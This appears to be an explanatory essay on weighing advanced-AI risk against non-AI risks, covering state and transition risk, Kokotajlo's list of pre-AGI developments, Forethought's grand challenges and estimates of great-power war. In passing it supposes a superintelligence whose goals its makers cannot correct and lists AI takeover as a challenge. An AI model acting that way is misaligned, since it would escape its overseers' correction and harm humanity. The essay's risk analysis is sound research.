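# Planning for advanced AI alongside war, pandemics, brain emulation and other non-AI risks and developments

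## Why plans for advanced AI must include other risks

Advanced AI means AI that can do most human intellectual work, or transform the economy and the balance of power between states. People who worry about it mostly study AI risk, the chance of catastrophe from AI systems that act against human interests or from people who use AI to seize power or do mass harm. The worst outcomes they consider are existential catastrophes, meaning human extinction or any permanent loss of most of humanity's potential. Non-AI risks, such as nuclear war or a pandemic from an engineered virus, would remain if AI progress stopped today, though AI can make them larger or smaller. Planning for both together means working out how each affects the other, then deciding how fast to develop AI and where to spend limited effort.

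Plans for advanced AI often assume that it will arrive in a world with today's governments, treaties and supply chains. That is a bad assumption for any plan that reaches more than a few years ahead, because the other risks keep changing. In *The Precipice revisited*, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord (2024) reassessed four major risks only four years after his book about them. He thought the danger from climate change was falling, thanks to progress on emissions and better evidence against extreme warming, and that the danger of nuclear war had risen since Russia invaded Ukraine. He also thought COVID-19 had exposed weak institutions but pushed vaccine development forward.

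Plans for advanced AI must include other risks partly because AI could bring some of them about by speeding up research. In a section on "a century in a decade", *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, from a research group called Forethought that studies the arrival of advanced AI, considers as much change as the world saw from 1925 to 2025 happening in a tenth of the time. That century produced penicillin and the theory of computation, but also biological weapons and the atomic bomb. Change that fast has no precedent, and clinical trials and factory construction may not speed up. But if AI speeds up research in many fields even slightly, some new weapons will arrive at about the same time as the AI.

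### Three cases

If two great powers went to war while both were building advanced AI, each government would have reasons to push its AI programme harder and test its systems less. The same war might wreck chip factories and power grids, setting AI back by years. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) warn that AI advances could also make a great-power war more likely by upsetting the balance of power.

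An engineered pandemic, caused by a pathogen that someone had designed or altered, could kill AI safety researchers along with everyone else and would occupy the officials who might otherwise be negotiating rules for AI. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagined do-it-yourself biology tools that would let anyone with basic training kill millions. AI could supply part of that training. Hendrycks and colleagues expect the spread of AI systems with a virologist's skills to lower the barriers for rogue actors.

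The third case is whole brain emulation, a computer model of a particular brain that is detailed enough to think and act as that brain would. An employer with one good emulated accountant could make a thousand copies for the price of the computing, and human accountants would soon need other work. In an interview with Andy Fitch for the blog of the *Los Angeles Review of Books*, Ord described what might follow if AI displaced labour on that scale. He expected tension between states, and desperate policies from governments that could not support people without wages. He also recalled the totalitarian experiments of the twentieth century and wondered what new ideologies might appear. The same worry applies to emulations, because the harm comes from the loss of wages.

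### Four kinds of link

The cases involve several different connections between AI and the rest of the world, and a planner has to keep them apart.

1. An outside event changes AI risk. A war that leads governments to skip safety tests raises it. A shock that slows AI development might lower it, if researchers use the extra time well.
2. AI progress changes an outside risk. AI that helps an amateur grow a virus makes a pandemic likelier, and AI that speeds up vaccine design makes one less deadly.
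3. One cause drives both. Great-power tension, meaning the expectation of a war between such states, can push governments to race in AI and to enlarge their nuclear arsenals at the same time.
4. AI risk and an outside risk compete for time and money. A biologist who leaves pandemic defence for AI safety has made one field stronger and the other weaker.

Confusing these relationships leads to bad plans. If tension drives both the AI race and the arms race, a treaty that slows AI may not reduce the number of warheads, while a measure that eases the tension helps with both. When risks compete for resources, none of them causes another, but a planner who overlooks the competition will commit the same budget twice. A single event can also raise AI risk in one way and lower it in another, as the war in the first case does, so it may not be possible to give a useful answer about whether a war would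 make AI more dangerous without specifying which war and when it happens.

In *Artificial intelligence as a positive and negative factor in global risk* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI safety, argued that, other things equal, safe AI should come before molecular nanotechnology, the hypothetical ability to build things atom by atom. He compared how much each technology would help people deal with the other. He thought success with AI would help a great deal with nanotechnology and nearly every other problem, while nanotechnology would mostly supply enormous computers, which would make AI easier to build but no easier to make safe.

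The argument depends heavily on the condition "other things equal". Developing AI sooner may leave less time to make it safe, in which case the better order comes with a lower chance of surviving the AI. Yudkowsky also limited the question to how much people can actually speed up or slow down a technology, which may not be much.

### State risks and transition risks

A distinction usually credited to Bostrom explains why only some dangers are a reason to hurry. A state risk comes from being in a particular condition and accumulates for as long as the condition lasts. A transition risk, which Bostrom calls a "step risk", comes from passing into a new condition. These definitions follow *State vs. step risk*, a wiki entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement.

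An asteroid strike is the standard state risk. Until people can deflect large asteroids, the chance that one will have hit by 2030 is higher than the chance that one will have hit by 2029. If the yearly probability of a catastrophe is *h*, and *h* stays constant, the probability of at least one catastrophe in *T* years is

1 − (1 − *h*)^*T*.

If a civilisation-ending asteroid strike had a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening each year, the chance of a strike would be about 1% over ten years and about 9.5% over a century. The one-in-a-thousand figure is invented, and the true one is far smaller. The yearly probability of catastrophe from all non-AI risks together is called the background hazard rate.

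The usual example of a transition risk is the launch of a superintelligence, a system far beyond human ability, which is a risk humanity faces once. The launch leads to disaster if the system has goals that its makers cannot correct, but if it works as they intended, that danger has passed. A ten-year delay adds ten years of asteroid risk, but launch risk does not build up with time in this way.

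According to the EA Forum entry, there is no presumption for or against delaying transition risks, and the right speed depends on the particular risk. A ten-year delay might lower the chance of a disastrous launch by allowing more safety research, but it might also raise that chance through cheaper chips and worsening rivalry. Meanwhile, state risks keep accumulating, including some that a well-behaved superintelligence could have removed. If survival is all that matters, a delay is worthwhile when it reduces the transition risk by more than it adds to the state risk. Formal timing models work through this comparison in detail.

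The same entry also argues that most existential risk comes from transitions, because natural risks tend to be state risks, human-made risks tend to be transition risks, and human-made risks are much the larger group. The weak premise is that human-made risks tend to be transition risks. Nuclear war is human-made, yet it behaves like a state risk, since every year with large arsenals and hostile governments adds exposure. Engineered pandemics look similar once the tools are widely available. A planner who accepted the argument would underestimate the danger of waiting.

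Bostrom judged the state risks of the pre-AI world to be low compared with the transition risk from AI, according to *Superintelligence 27*, a reading-group post on part of his book *Superintelligence*. The post also records an objection from Kenzi Amodei. Astronomers can detect about 10^22 stars and have seen no sign that any civilisation has spread among them, so some step between a star's birth and a spacefaring civilisation must be extremely hard to pass. This step, called the Great Filter, may lie behind humanity (perhaps life almost never begins) or ahead. A runaway superintelligence is unlikely to be the filter, because it would colonise space as visibly as its makers would have. So if the filter lies ahead, it is probably something else, and it probably strikes before advanced AI arrives.

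If it held, this objection would be a striking reason to worry more about everything other than AI. But it assumes that the filter lies ahead, which rests on disputed reasoning about what observers should expect to see. Readers of the post also argued that an AI could destroy its makers without then spreading into space, and that the known non-AI risks, even added together, don't look nearly deadly enough to stop almost every civilisation. The objection is perhaps best read as a modest reason to leave room for dangers that nobody has identified, though it gives planners very little in particular to prepare for.

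### Risk factors

Many things that matter for AI are hard to classify as state risks or transition risks, because they would probably not end civilisation by themselves. Ord calls them risk factors, which he described to Fitch as cross-cutting conditions that may pose no existential risk of their own but raise the overall level.

He took the idea from global health. Researchers there sort illness by disease, and they also ask how much illness would disappear if nobody smoked. Smoking is not a disease, but the question has an answer. Ord's version compares the chance of existential catastrophe as things stand with the chance if some factor vanished:

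contribution of a factor = P(catastrophe, as things stand) − P(catastrophe, without the factor).

He told Fitch that without great-power war over the coming century, perhaps one-tenth of the total existential risk would disappear. Conflict between great powers has added to the risk before, since one such war produced the atomic bomb and Cold War tensions then produced the huge arsenals. The figure is a considered guess, because there is no record of past existential catastrophes to count.

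Climate change shows how much a danger's direct effect can differ from its effect on other risks. Ord found it hard to imagine even severe warming destroying humanity, though he would not put the chance of surviving it above about 99%. He gave more weight to the possibility that governments would spend a century squabbling over who should do what, leaving them less able to respond to something worse.

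A nuclear exchange between great powers is included both in the risk from nuclear war and in the risk that great-power war contributes as a factor, so adding the two figures counts the same catastrophe twice.

### Differential technological development

If the order in which technologies arrive affects the danger, people can try to change the order. Nielsen (2024) writes in *Notes on Differential Technological Development* that humanity should hold back dangerous technologies and accelerate the ones that improve safety. Bostrom introduced the term "differential technological development" in a 2002 paper. He thought that, in a world of many independent powers with limited surveillance, someone would almost certainly evade a ban on a feasible and profitable technology, but that people could still influence how fast each technology arrived, and perhaps which arrived first. His 2019 version,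 quoted in the introductory article *Differential technological development*, is to slow the technologies that most raise existential risk and speed up those that reduce it, whether the risk comes from nature or from other technologies. For example, a planner might want fast vaccine production in place before the tools for designing new pathogens become cheap.

Speeding up protective technologies is the more practical half of the strategy, because one laboratory can do it alone. Slowing dangerous ones takes nearly everybody's cooperation, since a single developer who thinks the benefits outweigh the risks can go ahead. But protective technologies can be harder to develop, as Yudkowsky pointed out, because defence usually needs more sophistication than attack. For example, guns came centuries before bulletproof vests, and armies used smallpox as a weapon before anyone had a vaccine.

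Sorting technologies into safe and dangerous is also hard. Better computer hardware led to the internet, which helped people concerned about AI find each other. It also brings advanced AI sooner and can create a hardware overhang, a stock of computing power large enough for new AI software to run at great scale immediately. *Superintelligence 27* summarizes Bostrom as concluding that more hardware is bad on balance, and replies that people in the 1800s could just as easily have decided they had enough machines.

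### Where the ideas came from

Most of this vocabulary comes from a handful of writers. Yudkowsky's chapter in *Global Catastrophic Risks*, a 2008 Oxford collection edited by Bostrom and Milan Ćirković, treated AI both as a possible cause of catastrophe and as a possible defence against other catastrophes. Chapter 14 of Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) went further, covering the order in which technologies arrive, hardware, brain emulation, and state and step risks. The EA Forum entry notes that the distinction between state and step risks had already appeared in print, for example in a 2013 piece by Nick Beckstead. Ord's *The Precipice* (2020) discussed risk factors alongside individual risks and brought the subject to a wider readership. Bostrom has since written a paper on the timing of AI that is more favourable to speed than his book was, to judge by Mindplex's *Bostrom on AI development*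 and the reactions collected there. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo has listed outside developments that could matter before advanced AI arrives.

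## Listing the outside risks and developments and sorting them

Planning for advanced AI alongside other risks and developments first requires a list of them. Kokotajlo (2020) made a start in *Relevant pre-AGI possibilities*, a post for AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI. The post collects dozens of things that might happen before the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system able to learn and do all the tasks that humans do. Each would affect how safely AGI arrives.

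### A list from 2020

One way to fix plans that assume the world will stay as it is today is to reason so generally that later changes don't matter. The other, which Kokotajlo tried, is to brainstorm specific changes and check the reasoning against them.

He asked other people for ideas, searched the web and read existing lists, including Wikipedia's page of emerging technologies, a set of predictions by the futurist Ray Kurzweil and the projects of DARPA, the US military's research agency. He kept whatever seemed plausible and probably relevant to AI safety or policy. He made those judgements quickly and included doubtful cases, so an entry's presence on the list doesn't mean it is likely.

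The entries include cheaper computer chips, new addictive drugs, brain scanning, and the sudden destruction of a city where AI companies work. One entry, global catastrophes, covers nuclear war, pandemics, a solar storm that knocks out the world's electricity grids, and a volcanic eruption that cuts world farm output by a tenth.

Tags mark which part of the AI problem an entry might affect. TML (timelines) is for entries that could change how long advanced AI takes to develop. TAS (technical AI safety) covers how hard it is to make advanced AI safe and what research that would take. POL (policy) includes how easily governments and companies can coordinate. CHA is for chaos, and MIS is for anything else. Chaos has its own tag partly because flexible plans are worth more in a disorderly world than plans that depend on specific predictions.

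### Generating futures at random

Kokotajlo also worked with Asya Bergal to build a button that generates imaginary futures from the list. The user gives each entry a probability of happening in a way that matters before advanced AI arrives. The button then picks entries at random according to those probabilities.

The randomness counters people's usual habit of starting a scenario with a feature they care about, such as an AI takeover, and then inventing a past to justify it. Kokotajlo also doubted that he could sample fairly from his own beliefs just by imagining. He once decided that his probabilities were too high, because the futures the button generated were too crazy.

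The button's main fault is that it ignores links between entries. Suppose a user gives a 10% chance to a war over Taiwan and a 10% chance to the destruction of a major chip factory (both figures are made up). If the button draws them independently, both occur in 1% of futures. But if a war would destroy the factory in 80% of cases, both should occur in 8% of futures, and the share with at least one of them falls from 19% to 12%. So the button generates too many futures with a single disaster and too few with several, which are the futures where plans are most likely to fail.

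Kokotajlo suggested getting around most of this by working in five-year steps. The user enters probabilities for the next five years only, generates the events, treats them as history, and revises every probability before generating the next five years. A war in the first period can therefore raise the chance of a chip shortage in the second. Whether AGI arrives in a given year depends on a random number. Draws within one period are still independent, though, and five years is long enough for a war and most of what follows from it. Shorter steps would help, but the user would have to revise dozens of probabilities each time.

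### How some entries had turned out by late 2026

Kokotajlo thought that researchers might develop narrow AI that understood human language well, and that code-completion software could multiply programmers' productivity. Models that understand language well soon arrived, and Forethought's *Which type of transformative AI will come first?* estimates that about a billion people were using chatbots at least weekly some three years after ChatGPT launched. These models are not narrow, however, since they also write code and answer hard science questions.

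He listed a rush towards AGI and a rush away from it as alternatives, and the rush towards it happened. According to Forethought, the computing used in leading training runs has grown about 4.5 times a year since 2010. Moore's law, the old trend for the number of transistors on a chip to double about every two years, would give about 1.4 times a year. Better chip designs explain some of the difference, but much of it must come from developers spending more. There was also some pressure in the other direction. *The best AI bill yet may not get far*, a mid-2026 issue of the AI policy newsletter Transformer, reports that the AI company Anthropic had called for the world to have the option of slowing or pausing development.

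The entry on public and government attention also looks right, since President Trump had signed an order creating a voluntary scheme for evaluating the most advanced models. The entry on governments taking over AI companies had come true only in part, if at all. Transformer mentions reports that senior US officials had discussed taking shares in the big AI companies, which would fall far short of nationalising them.

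The COVID-19 pandemic was already under way when the list came out. Kokotajlo expected a global catastrophe to slow research, though it might also draw attention to useful projects. COVID-19 may have slowed AI research somewhat but didn't stop it. Forethought notes that the best language models went from barely coherent in 2019 to fluent by early 2023. A much deadlier pandemic could have a different effect.

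These five are among the easier entries to check, so they aren't a fair test of the whole list. Kokotajlo warned that he had spent only a few seconds on each preset probability and that it was unclear what would count as an entry coming true.

### Grand challenges

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, Forethought's Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse approached the problem from the opposite direction. Kokotajlo asked what might happen to the world before AGI. They asked what would happen to it if AI sped up research enormously, and called the most important results "grand challenges". A development qualifies if decisions about how to handle it change the expected value of the future by at least

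0.001 × (value of a civilisation that does as well as possible − value of immediate, painless extinction).

Nobody can measure a thousandth of the value of the future, so this threshold is mainly a reminder to rank risks and developments by their consequences.

The list covers AI takeover, highly destructive technologies, and ways for a small group to seize power or make its values permanent. It also covers the moral and legal status of digital minds, the ownership of resources in space, competition that rewards recklessness, and damage to people's ability to reason together. It includes good outcomes, such as shared wealth, that a badly run transition could squander, and it allows for challenges that nobody has thought of.

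War and engineered pandemics appear on both lists, for different reasons. Kokotajlo included them mostly because they could disrupt AI development or policy, while MacAskill and Moorhouse included them because AI could make them more likely or more destructive. A planner needs to consider both effects. Other items fit only one list. A large earthquake in San Francisco could break up a leading AI project, but AI has no effect on earthquakes. Settling other star systems might matter enormously, but it would happen long after advanced AI arrives, so it can't affect how AI arrives.

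### The order of AI's own effects

Neither list puts its items in order. Forethought's *The first type of transformative AI?* (2025), an earlier edition of the newsletter essay, argues that knowing which of AI's effects will come first is at least as useful for planning as knowing when AGI will arrive. Early effects change who holds power and what tools people have when the later ones come.

The essay compares three possible paths. In a "silent intelligence explosion", AI changes the world little until a breakthrough leads rapidly to superintelligence. In that case, preparing to automate safety research looks especially valuable, and most other problems can wait until AI can help. In a "turbocharged economy", AI spreads through industry and research first, and many people lose their jobs before AGI exists. Governments may have fallen behind by then, so planners would want some protection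 against weak or captured governments. On the "epistemics first" path, AI changes how people find information and make decisions before it has more dramatic effects. If those changes go well, agreements that look hopeless now might become possible.

Someone who thinks only about AGI is betting either that the world will take the silent path or that the same actions are best on every path. One reason to bet on the silent path is that progress might be too fast for anything else to change first. Another is that few people would be paying attention during a silent explosion, so each of them could do more good. Forethought replies that technologies rarely advance in large jumps and that today's systems already seem close to being able to transform parts of society. That is a good reply, although a billion people could use chatbots without changing how their governments work. Forethought also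 replies that nobody seems well placed to help on the silent path anyway, but it calls this a subjective judgement.

In *Preparing for Launch*, Fist, Burga and Hwang agree that the order in which AI capabilities arrive may matter as much as which ones arrive. They want the United States to speed up beneficial and defensive technologies.

All three of Forethought's paths are about AI alone, but the reasoning also applies to outside events. A war that came first would change who held power and which tools they had, just as an early wave of automation would. *Which questions can't we punt?*, an essay on priorities for AI strategy research, lists as an open question whether conflicts or disasters might "flip the gameboard" during the early years of advanced AI.

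### Five questions for sorting

A long list is only useful once a planner has sorted it. The first of these questions are about what an item is, and the later ones are about what anyone can do about it.

1. Would the harm remain if AI progress stopped today? A supervolcano would erupt anyway, but a takeover by some future AI system would not happen, so it belongs under AI risk. The question is about further progress. Whatever help existing chatbots can give an amateur virologist is already part of the background.

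2. Is it a state risk or a transition risk? The answer tells the planner whether waiting adds to the danger. Some items are neither. Cheap energy isn't a catastrophe, and it is on the list only for its effect on AI.

3. Which way does it push AI risk? This needs two answers, one about whether advanced AI comes sooner or later and one about whether people will handle it better or worse when it comes. "Unclear" is a fair overall verdict if both effects are on paper.

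4. Is it likely before advanced AI? Kokotajlo pointed out that if science in general slows down, other new technologies arrive later along with AI, but wars and eruptions don't wait. More of them would then come before AI. Forecasts about technology deserve particular suspicion. Forethought quotes an optimistic case for hypertext from 1991 which held that it would take a long time, and perhaps forever, to match the telephone or television in number of users.

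5. Can anyone affect it? Reducing the damage counts, even if nobody can prevent the event. It also matters whether the work can wait. *Which questions can't we punt?* recommends leaving aside whatever AI will soon make much easier, and guesses that AI could multiply the capacity for strategy research a hundredfold in about five years, with a range from 1.5 to 15. A treaty that takes years to negotiate can't wait for that.

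The table gives a rough judgement on each question for eight items, assuming that advanced AI arrives within about ten years. Several of these judgements would change if it arrived later.

| Item | Harm without more AI progress? | State or transition? | Push on AI risk | Before advanced AI? | Can anyone affect it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| War over Taiwan | Yes | State | Both ways: fewer chips, more haste | Possible | Yes, mainly governments |
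| Engineered pandemic | Yes, and AI may add to it | State, once the tools are common | Unclear: disrupts AI development and safety work | Possible | Yes |
| Whole brain emulation | Yes | Transition | Both ways | Unlikely | Yes, through research funding |
| Embryo selection for intelligence | Perhaps, through social upheaval | Transition | Both ways: more talent for AI and for safety | Too slow to matter | Yes, through law and funding |
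| Cheap energy | Little | Neither | Slightly up: cheaper computing | Possible | Yes, through investment |
| Supervolcano | Yes | State | Unclear: slower research, more conflict | Very unlikely | Only the damage |
| Quantum computers that break today's encryption | Yes | Transition | Up: no project can keep a lead | Uncertain | Yes, with newer encryption |
| Major earthquake in San Francisco | Yes | State | Unclear: could break up a leading project | Unlikely | Only the damage |

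Cheap energy probably matters no more than the table suggests. Kokotajlo's impression in 2020 was that energy, raw materials and unskilled labour together made up less than half the cost of computing. If all three became free, a fixed budget would buy less than twice as much computing. The computing used in training runs, growing 4.5 times a year, already doubles in under six months. A new source of electricity would matter more if developers couldn't get enough at any price.

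Embryo selection can be left out because children take so long to grow up. Someone selected as an embryo in 2026 might start doing research around 2050. If advanced AI took forty years instead of ten, embryo selection would be worth reconsidering, since Kokotajlo thought genetic changes could speed up research that depends on "genius" more than on money or experience. They could also increase the number of people able to do great harm.

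Brain emulation is hard to sort because Kokotajlo classed an emulation as a form of AGI. If emulations came first, they could themselves be the advanced AI in the fourth question. Emulation looked distant when he wrote, since researchers still couldn't accurately simulate the behaviour of a tiny worm, *C. elegans*, even though they had mapped every connection between its neurons.

### Common errors

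AI-enabled pandemics are easy to count twice. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) reasonably includes biological weapons made with an AI model's help, but a planner who puts its list next to a list of pandemic risks will have the same deaths in both lists. Suppose the chance of a catastrophic engineered pandemic is 3%, and would be 2% if AI progress stopped. The planner should enter 2% under pandemics and 1% under AI. Entering 3% under pandemics and 1% under AI would overstate the total as 4%.

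Separate rows also make linked events look independent. Tension between the United States and China makes a war over Taiwan more likely and gives both governments a reason to fund code-breaking. A volcanic eruption that ruined harvests could start a war elsewhere. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect successes on different grand challenges to be linked too, because a society that reasons better should make fewer mistakes on all of them. A planner can at least note any shared cause beside each row and avoid multiplying the probabilities as if the events were independent.

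The last error is to record that something matters without recording the direction of its effect. Kokotajlo's tags make this error easy, because faster progress in computer chips and a halt to that progress would both count as changes to timelines. He is more careful in the notes under his entries. For example, more investment in AGI might bring it sooner and leave a smaller share of the money for safety, but it might also shrink the hardware overhang, so a new system would have fewer spare chips to spread onto. A planner who recorded only that "investment affects AI risk" could use that to argue for more investment or for less.

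## Estimating how large the background risks are

Planners need a rough estimate of the size of each outside risk. To weigh a delay in AI against the danger of waiting, they need each estimate as a yearly probability. Great powers have fought each other often enough to give a rough historical rate for such wars, but estimates of the worst outcomes depend on extrapolation or opinion.

A figure for "the risk of war" means little until someone specifies which outcome it covers. A great-power war might end after killing a few thousand soldiers. A catastrophe, by one common definition, kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years, and extinction kills everyone. The yearly rates for these outcomes can differ by a factor of a thousand or more.

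### From wars per century to a yearly rate

Stephen Clare, who later wrote 80,000 Hours' *Great power conflict* for a non-profit that advises people on careers, began with the historical record. Great powers have fought each other about twice a century for the past five hundred years, which suggests a 2% chance each year. If that rate still applied after the Second World War, the probability of no such war from 1945 to 2022 was

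0.98^77 ≈ 0.21.

On that view the long peace was lucky, but not lucky enough to refute the 2% figure. Clare called this the constant-risk hypothesis. The argument for it is that states still compete without a world government and their leaders still make mistakes. The alternative, the durable-peace hypothesis, is that something made great-power war much rarer after 1945. Nuclear deterrence is the most plausible cause, and growing trade may have helped. The spread of democracy explains less, because the Soviet Union wasn't a democracy and neither China nor Russia is one now.

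Clare asked himself how plausible each hypothesis would look if he didn't know how long the peace had lasted. He settled on 65% for constant risk and 35% for durable peace. He also assumed that a durable peace would cut the yearly chance of war by 80%, to 0.4%, which makes the probability of 77 peaceful years about 0.735. Bayes' rule then multiplies each prior by how well the hypothesis predicted what happened:

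constant risk: 0.65 × 0.211 ≈ 0.137

durable peace: 0.35 × 0.735 ≈ 0.257.

The probability of constant risk is now 0.137/0.394, or 35%, so durable peace is now the more likely hypothesis, at 65%. Over the following 77 years, the chance of at least one war is 79% under constant risk and 27% under durable peace. Weighting these by the probability of each hypothesis gives an overall chance of about 45%.

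Turning a probability *P* over *T* years into a yearly rate *h* means running the earlier formula for accumulating risk backwards:

*h* = 1 − (1 − *P*)^(1/*T*) = 1 − 0.55^(1/77) ≈ 0.008.

That is about 0.8% a year. Simply dividing 45% by 77 would give 0.6%, which is too low.

The 0.8% is an average over the whole period. In Clare's model, every further year of peace is evidence for the durable-peace hypothesis, so the rate starts at nearly 1% and falls to about 0.6% by the end. Someone planning for the next ten years should use the higher figure, which gives about a 9% chance of war in that time.

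### How firm the 45% is

Clare checked how much his priors mattered. Starting with 80% on constant risk raises the answer to 55%, and starting with 40% lowers it to 35%. The assumed effect of a durable peace matters more. If a durable peace had cut the yearly chance of war by half instead of 80%, the same calculation would give 65%, and a cut of 95% would give 29%. Historical data can't determine the size of this effect, because the only evidence for it is the peace it is supposed to explain.

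The Korean War is another problem. American and Chinese troops fought each other in it until 1953, but Clare leaves it out of his 77 years. If China already counted as a great power in 1950, the record contains one war instead of none. That raises the probability of the constant-risk hypothesis from 65% to about 73%, instead of lowering it, and the chance of another war in the next 77 years becomes about 65%.

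Clare's figures also vary. In a companion piece he put the chance of a great-power war by 2100 at about 35%, or a little under 0.6% a year. For 80,000 Hours he gave about one in three before 2050, or roughly 1.5% a year, although his earlier model implies only 22% for that period. The higher figure is a judgement that also draws on current tensions and other people's forecasts. Estimates made this way are probably accurate to within a factor of two or three, which is better than most of the estimates that follow.

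### How large a war could get

In a standard dataset of 95 wars between states, the median war killed about 8,000 people in battle, but the mean was 334,000 because a few wars were enormous. The Second World War alone accounts for almost 17 million battle deaths.

Researchers often describe the severity of wars with a power law, in which the probability that a war kills at least *x* people is proportional to *x*^−*k*. The smaller *k* is, the more likely very large wars are. *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars* (Clauset, Walter and colleagues, 2025) reports a fit equivalent to a *k* of 0.53 for wars with more than about 7,000 battle deaths. At that value, wars with at least 100,000 battle deaths are about 30% as common as wars with at least 10,000.

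Extending the curve to extinction takes one line of arithmetic. About half of the wars in the dataset passed 7,000 deaths, and killing 8 billion people would take a war about 1.1 million times larger than that:

0.5 × (1,100,000)^−0.53 ≈ 0.0003.

In *Only the Dead*, the political scientist Bear Braumoeller reached nearly the same figure, at least a 1 in 3,300 chance for any given war. Because Braumoeller had counted only battle deaths, Clare doubled the figure. He also assumed that a war starts every two years. If the risk is constant, this gives about a 2.3% chance of an extinction-level war over 77 years. Under durable peace, he assumed 80% fewer wars and, as *Can a war cause human extinction* points out, half the extinction risk per war, which gives about 0.2%. The weighted average of the two estimates is just under 1%.

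Cirillo and Taleb (2015), in *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*, studied 565 conflicts from the past two thousand years, each with more than 3,000 casualties. They found a tail so fat that the average conflict would have infinitely many victims. That can't be right, since no war can kill more people than there are. To deal with the limit, they transformed each death toll *Y* into

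*L* − *H* log((*H* − *Y*) / (*H* − *L*)),

where *L* is the smallest toll under study and *H* is the world's population. The formula barely changes ordinary wars, but it moves a war that kills everyone out to infinity, where the standard mathematics of extreme events works. They fitted a curve to the transformed numbers and converted the result back.

For conflicts with at least 145,000 deaths, the estimated true average is about 37 million deaths after scaling each toll up to today's population. The average of the recorded conflicts is only 18 million. Past wars are therefore a poor guide to expected losses, because a few very large wars dominate the true average and the record may not yet contain one of the largest.

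Cirillo and Taleb also doubt that the long peace shows a fall in the risk of war. Conflicts with more than 5 million deaths have come 93 years apart on average, so sixty years without one is unremarkable. But that average uses unscaled death tolls, and it drops to 35 years when tolls are scaled to today's population. If such conflicts arrive at random, the probability of sixty years without one is about 18% with a 35-year average gap and 52% with a 93-year gap. Both are compatible with unchanged risk, but unchanged risk is harder to argue for at 18%.

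Clare objected that Braumoeller's model treats the size of a war as a random draw. A border fight between China and India could grow far larger than one between Belize and Guatemala. Nuclear-armed states also seem to avoid letting minor clashes escalate. An extinction-level war would be more than a hundred times larger than the Second World War, so leaders would have strong reasons to stop it long before it reached that size.

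Clauset and colleagues measured how wars grow by dividing each year's battle deaths by the previous year's for conflicts between 1946 and 2008. Fighting was about as likely to intensify as to die down. In each additional year of war, there was roughly a 10% risk that deaths would double and a 1% risk that they would rise tenfold or more. Very large civil wars tended to shrink, but wars between states did not.

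This finding would be alarming if more data supported it. The evidence on wars between states consists of 97 year-to-year changes from 18 conflicts, none of them an all-out war between nuclear-armed great powers. To reproduce the sizes of past interstate wars, Clauset and colleagues borrowed the escalation pattern from civil wars, multiplied the starting size by 20 and, in the version that fitted best, made wars escalate twice as fast. Their simulation shows that random escalation could have produced the historical record, but not whether a war would keep growing after most of the possible combatants were dead.

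The choice of curve is also in doubt. In his critique, *Can a war cause human extinction*, Vasco Grilo fitted other distributions to the same kind of data. A power law gave an extinction risk of about 0.012% a year, close to Clare's figure. The generalised Pareto distribution, a broader family that includes power laws, gave exactly zero. The median across more than a hundred types of distribution was about one chance in 16 trillion a year.

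Clare replied that a number that small can't describe a world with about 12,000 nuclear warheads and continuing research on biological weapons. That seems right, since death tolls from wars with muskets and artillery contain no information about engineered pathogens. But the same argument counts against the power law. Historical data can support estimates for wars up to about the size of the world wars, but estimates for larger wars depend mostly on the choice of curve.

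Clare, writing for 80,000 Hours, called the result from Braumoeller's model too high and put the chance of an extinction-level war this century between 0.025% and 1%. He got the low end by adding 0.005% for each of five routes: conventional war, nuclear weapons, biological weapons, AI and weapons not yet invented. A planner who already counts military AI under AI risk would need to leave out the AI share to avoid counting it twice. Clare treated collapse and other lasting damage separately, and thought they might add about as much risk again.

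### What experts and forecasters expect

Where there is too little historical evidence to estimate a risk, the alternative is to ask people for their judgment. In *The Precipice*, Ord estimated the chance of existential catastrophe over the next hundred years, giving his figures as rough orders of magnitude. He put all natural risks together at 1 in 10,000, and nuclear war and climate change at about 1 in 1,000 each. He put engineered pandemics and unforeseen human-made dangers at 1 in 30 each, other human-made dangers at 1 in 50, and AI at 1 in 10.

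Combining everything except AI gives about 9% for the century, or 0.09% a year. Nearly all of it comes from engineered pandemics and dangers that Ord could not specify, so the total is mainly a judgement about technologies that don't exist yet. It is a poor guide to any particular decade, because the true rate could be much lower until those technologies arrive and much higher afterwards.

The Forecasting Research Institute ran its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament in 2022 to see whether debate would bring such estimates closer together. Experts on particular risks and on existential risk generally spent months forecasting and trying to persuade each other, alongside superforecasters, who have excellent records on short-term political and economic questions. By the end, the median expert gave a 20% chance that a catastrophe would kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2100, and a 6% chance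 of extinction. The median superforecaster gave 9% and 1%. These totals include AI, and because they are medians, subtracting the AI figures doesn't reliably give the risk from everything else.

The nuclear forecasts are easier to use. Experts put the chance of a nuclear catastrophe at 8% and superforecasters put it at 4%, a twofold gap. For extinction through nuclear war, their estimates were 0.55% and 0.074%, about a sevenfold gap. For extinction by an engineered pathogen, they were 1% and 0.01%, about a hundredfold gap.

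Neither group is reliable enough to settle the matter. Superforecasters built their records on questions that resolve within a year or two. The experts know far more about each danger, but many of them chose their field because they already thought the danger was serious. The tournament's estimates are best treated as a range, with more trust in the figures for catastrophe than in those for extinction.

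Nuclear weapons have existed since 1945, but other estimates of the extinction risk they pose are no closer together. *Risks from great power conflicts* (Tse, 2018) mentions academics at an Oxford conference who put the risk at 1% this century. 80,000 Hours has estimated about 0.01%, a hundred times lower, for an existential catastrophe caused directly by nuclear weapons.

In 2024 the Forecasting Research Institute published another study, whose forecasts can be checked sooner because they run only to 2045. The median expert gave a 5% chance of a nuclear war killing more than 10 million people by then, and superforecasters gave 1%, or about 0.25% and 0.05% a year. The superforecasters' annual rate is nearly the same as the one implied by the 2022 tournament, although the 2024 study's death threshold is about eighty times lower. Different people answered, but the similarity suggests that forecasters'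 probabilities are not very sensitive to the death toll in the question.

80,000 Hours also collected predictions from Metaculus, a site that combines forecasts from many users. In March 2023, its forecasters gave a 20% chance of a third world war before 2050, defined to include more than 10 million deaths. That is 0.8% a year, as high as Clare's modelled rate for great-power wars of any size. A few months later, they gave a 17% chance of a war between the United States and China before 2035, and a 19% chance of one between China and India. If the two were independent, the chance of at least one by 2035 would be about a third, as high as Clare's estimate for all great-power wars by 2050.

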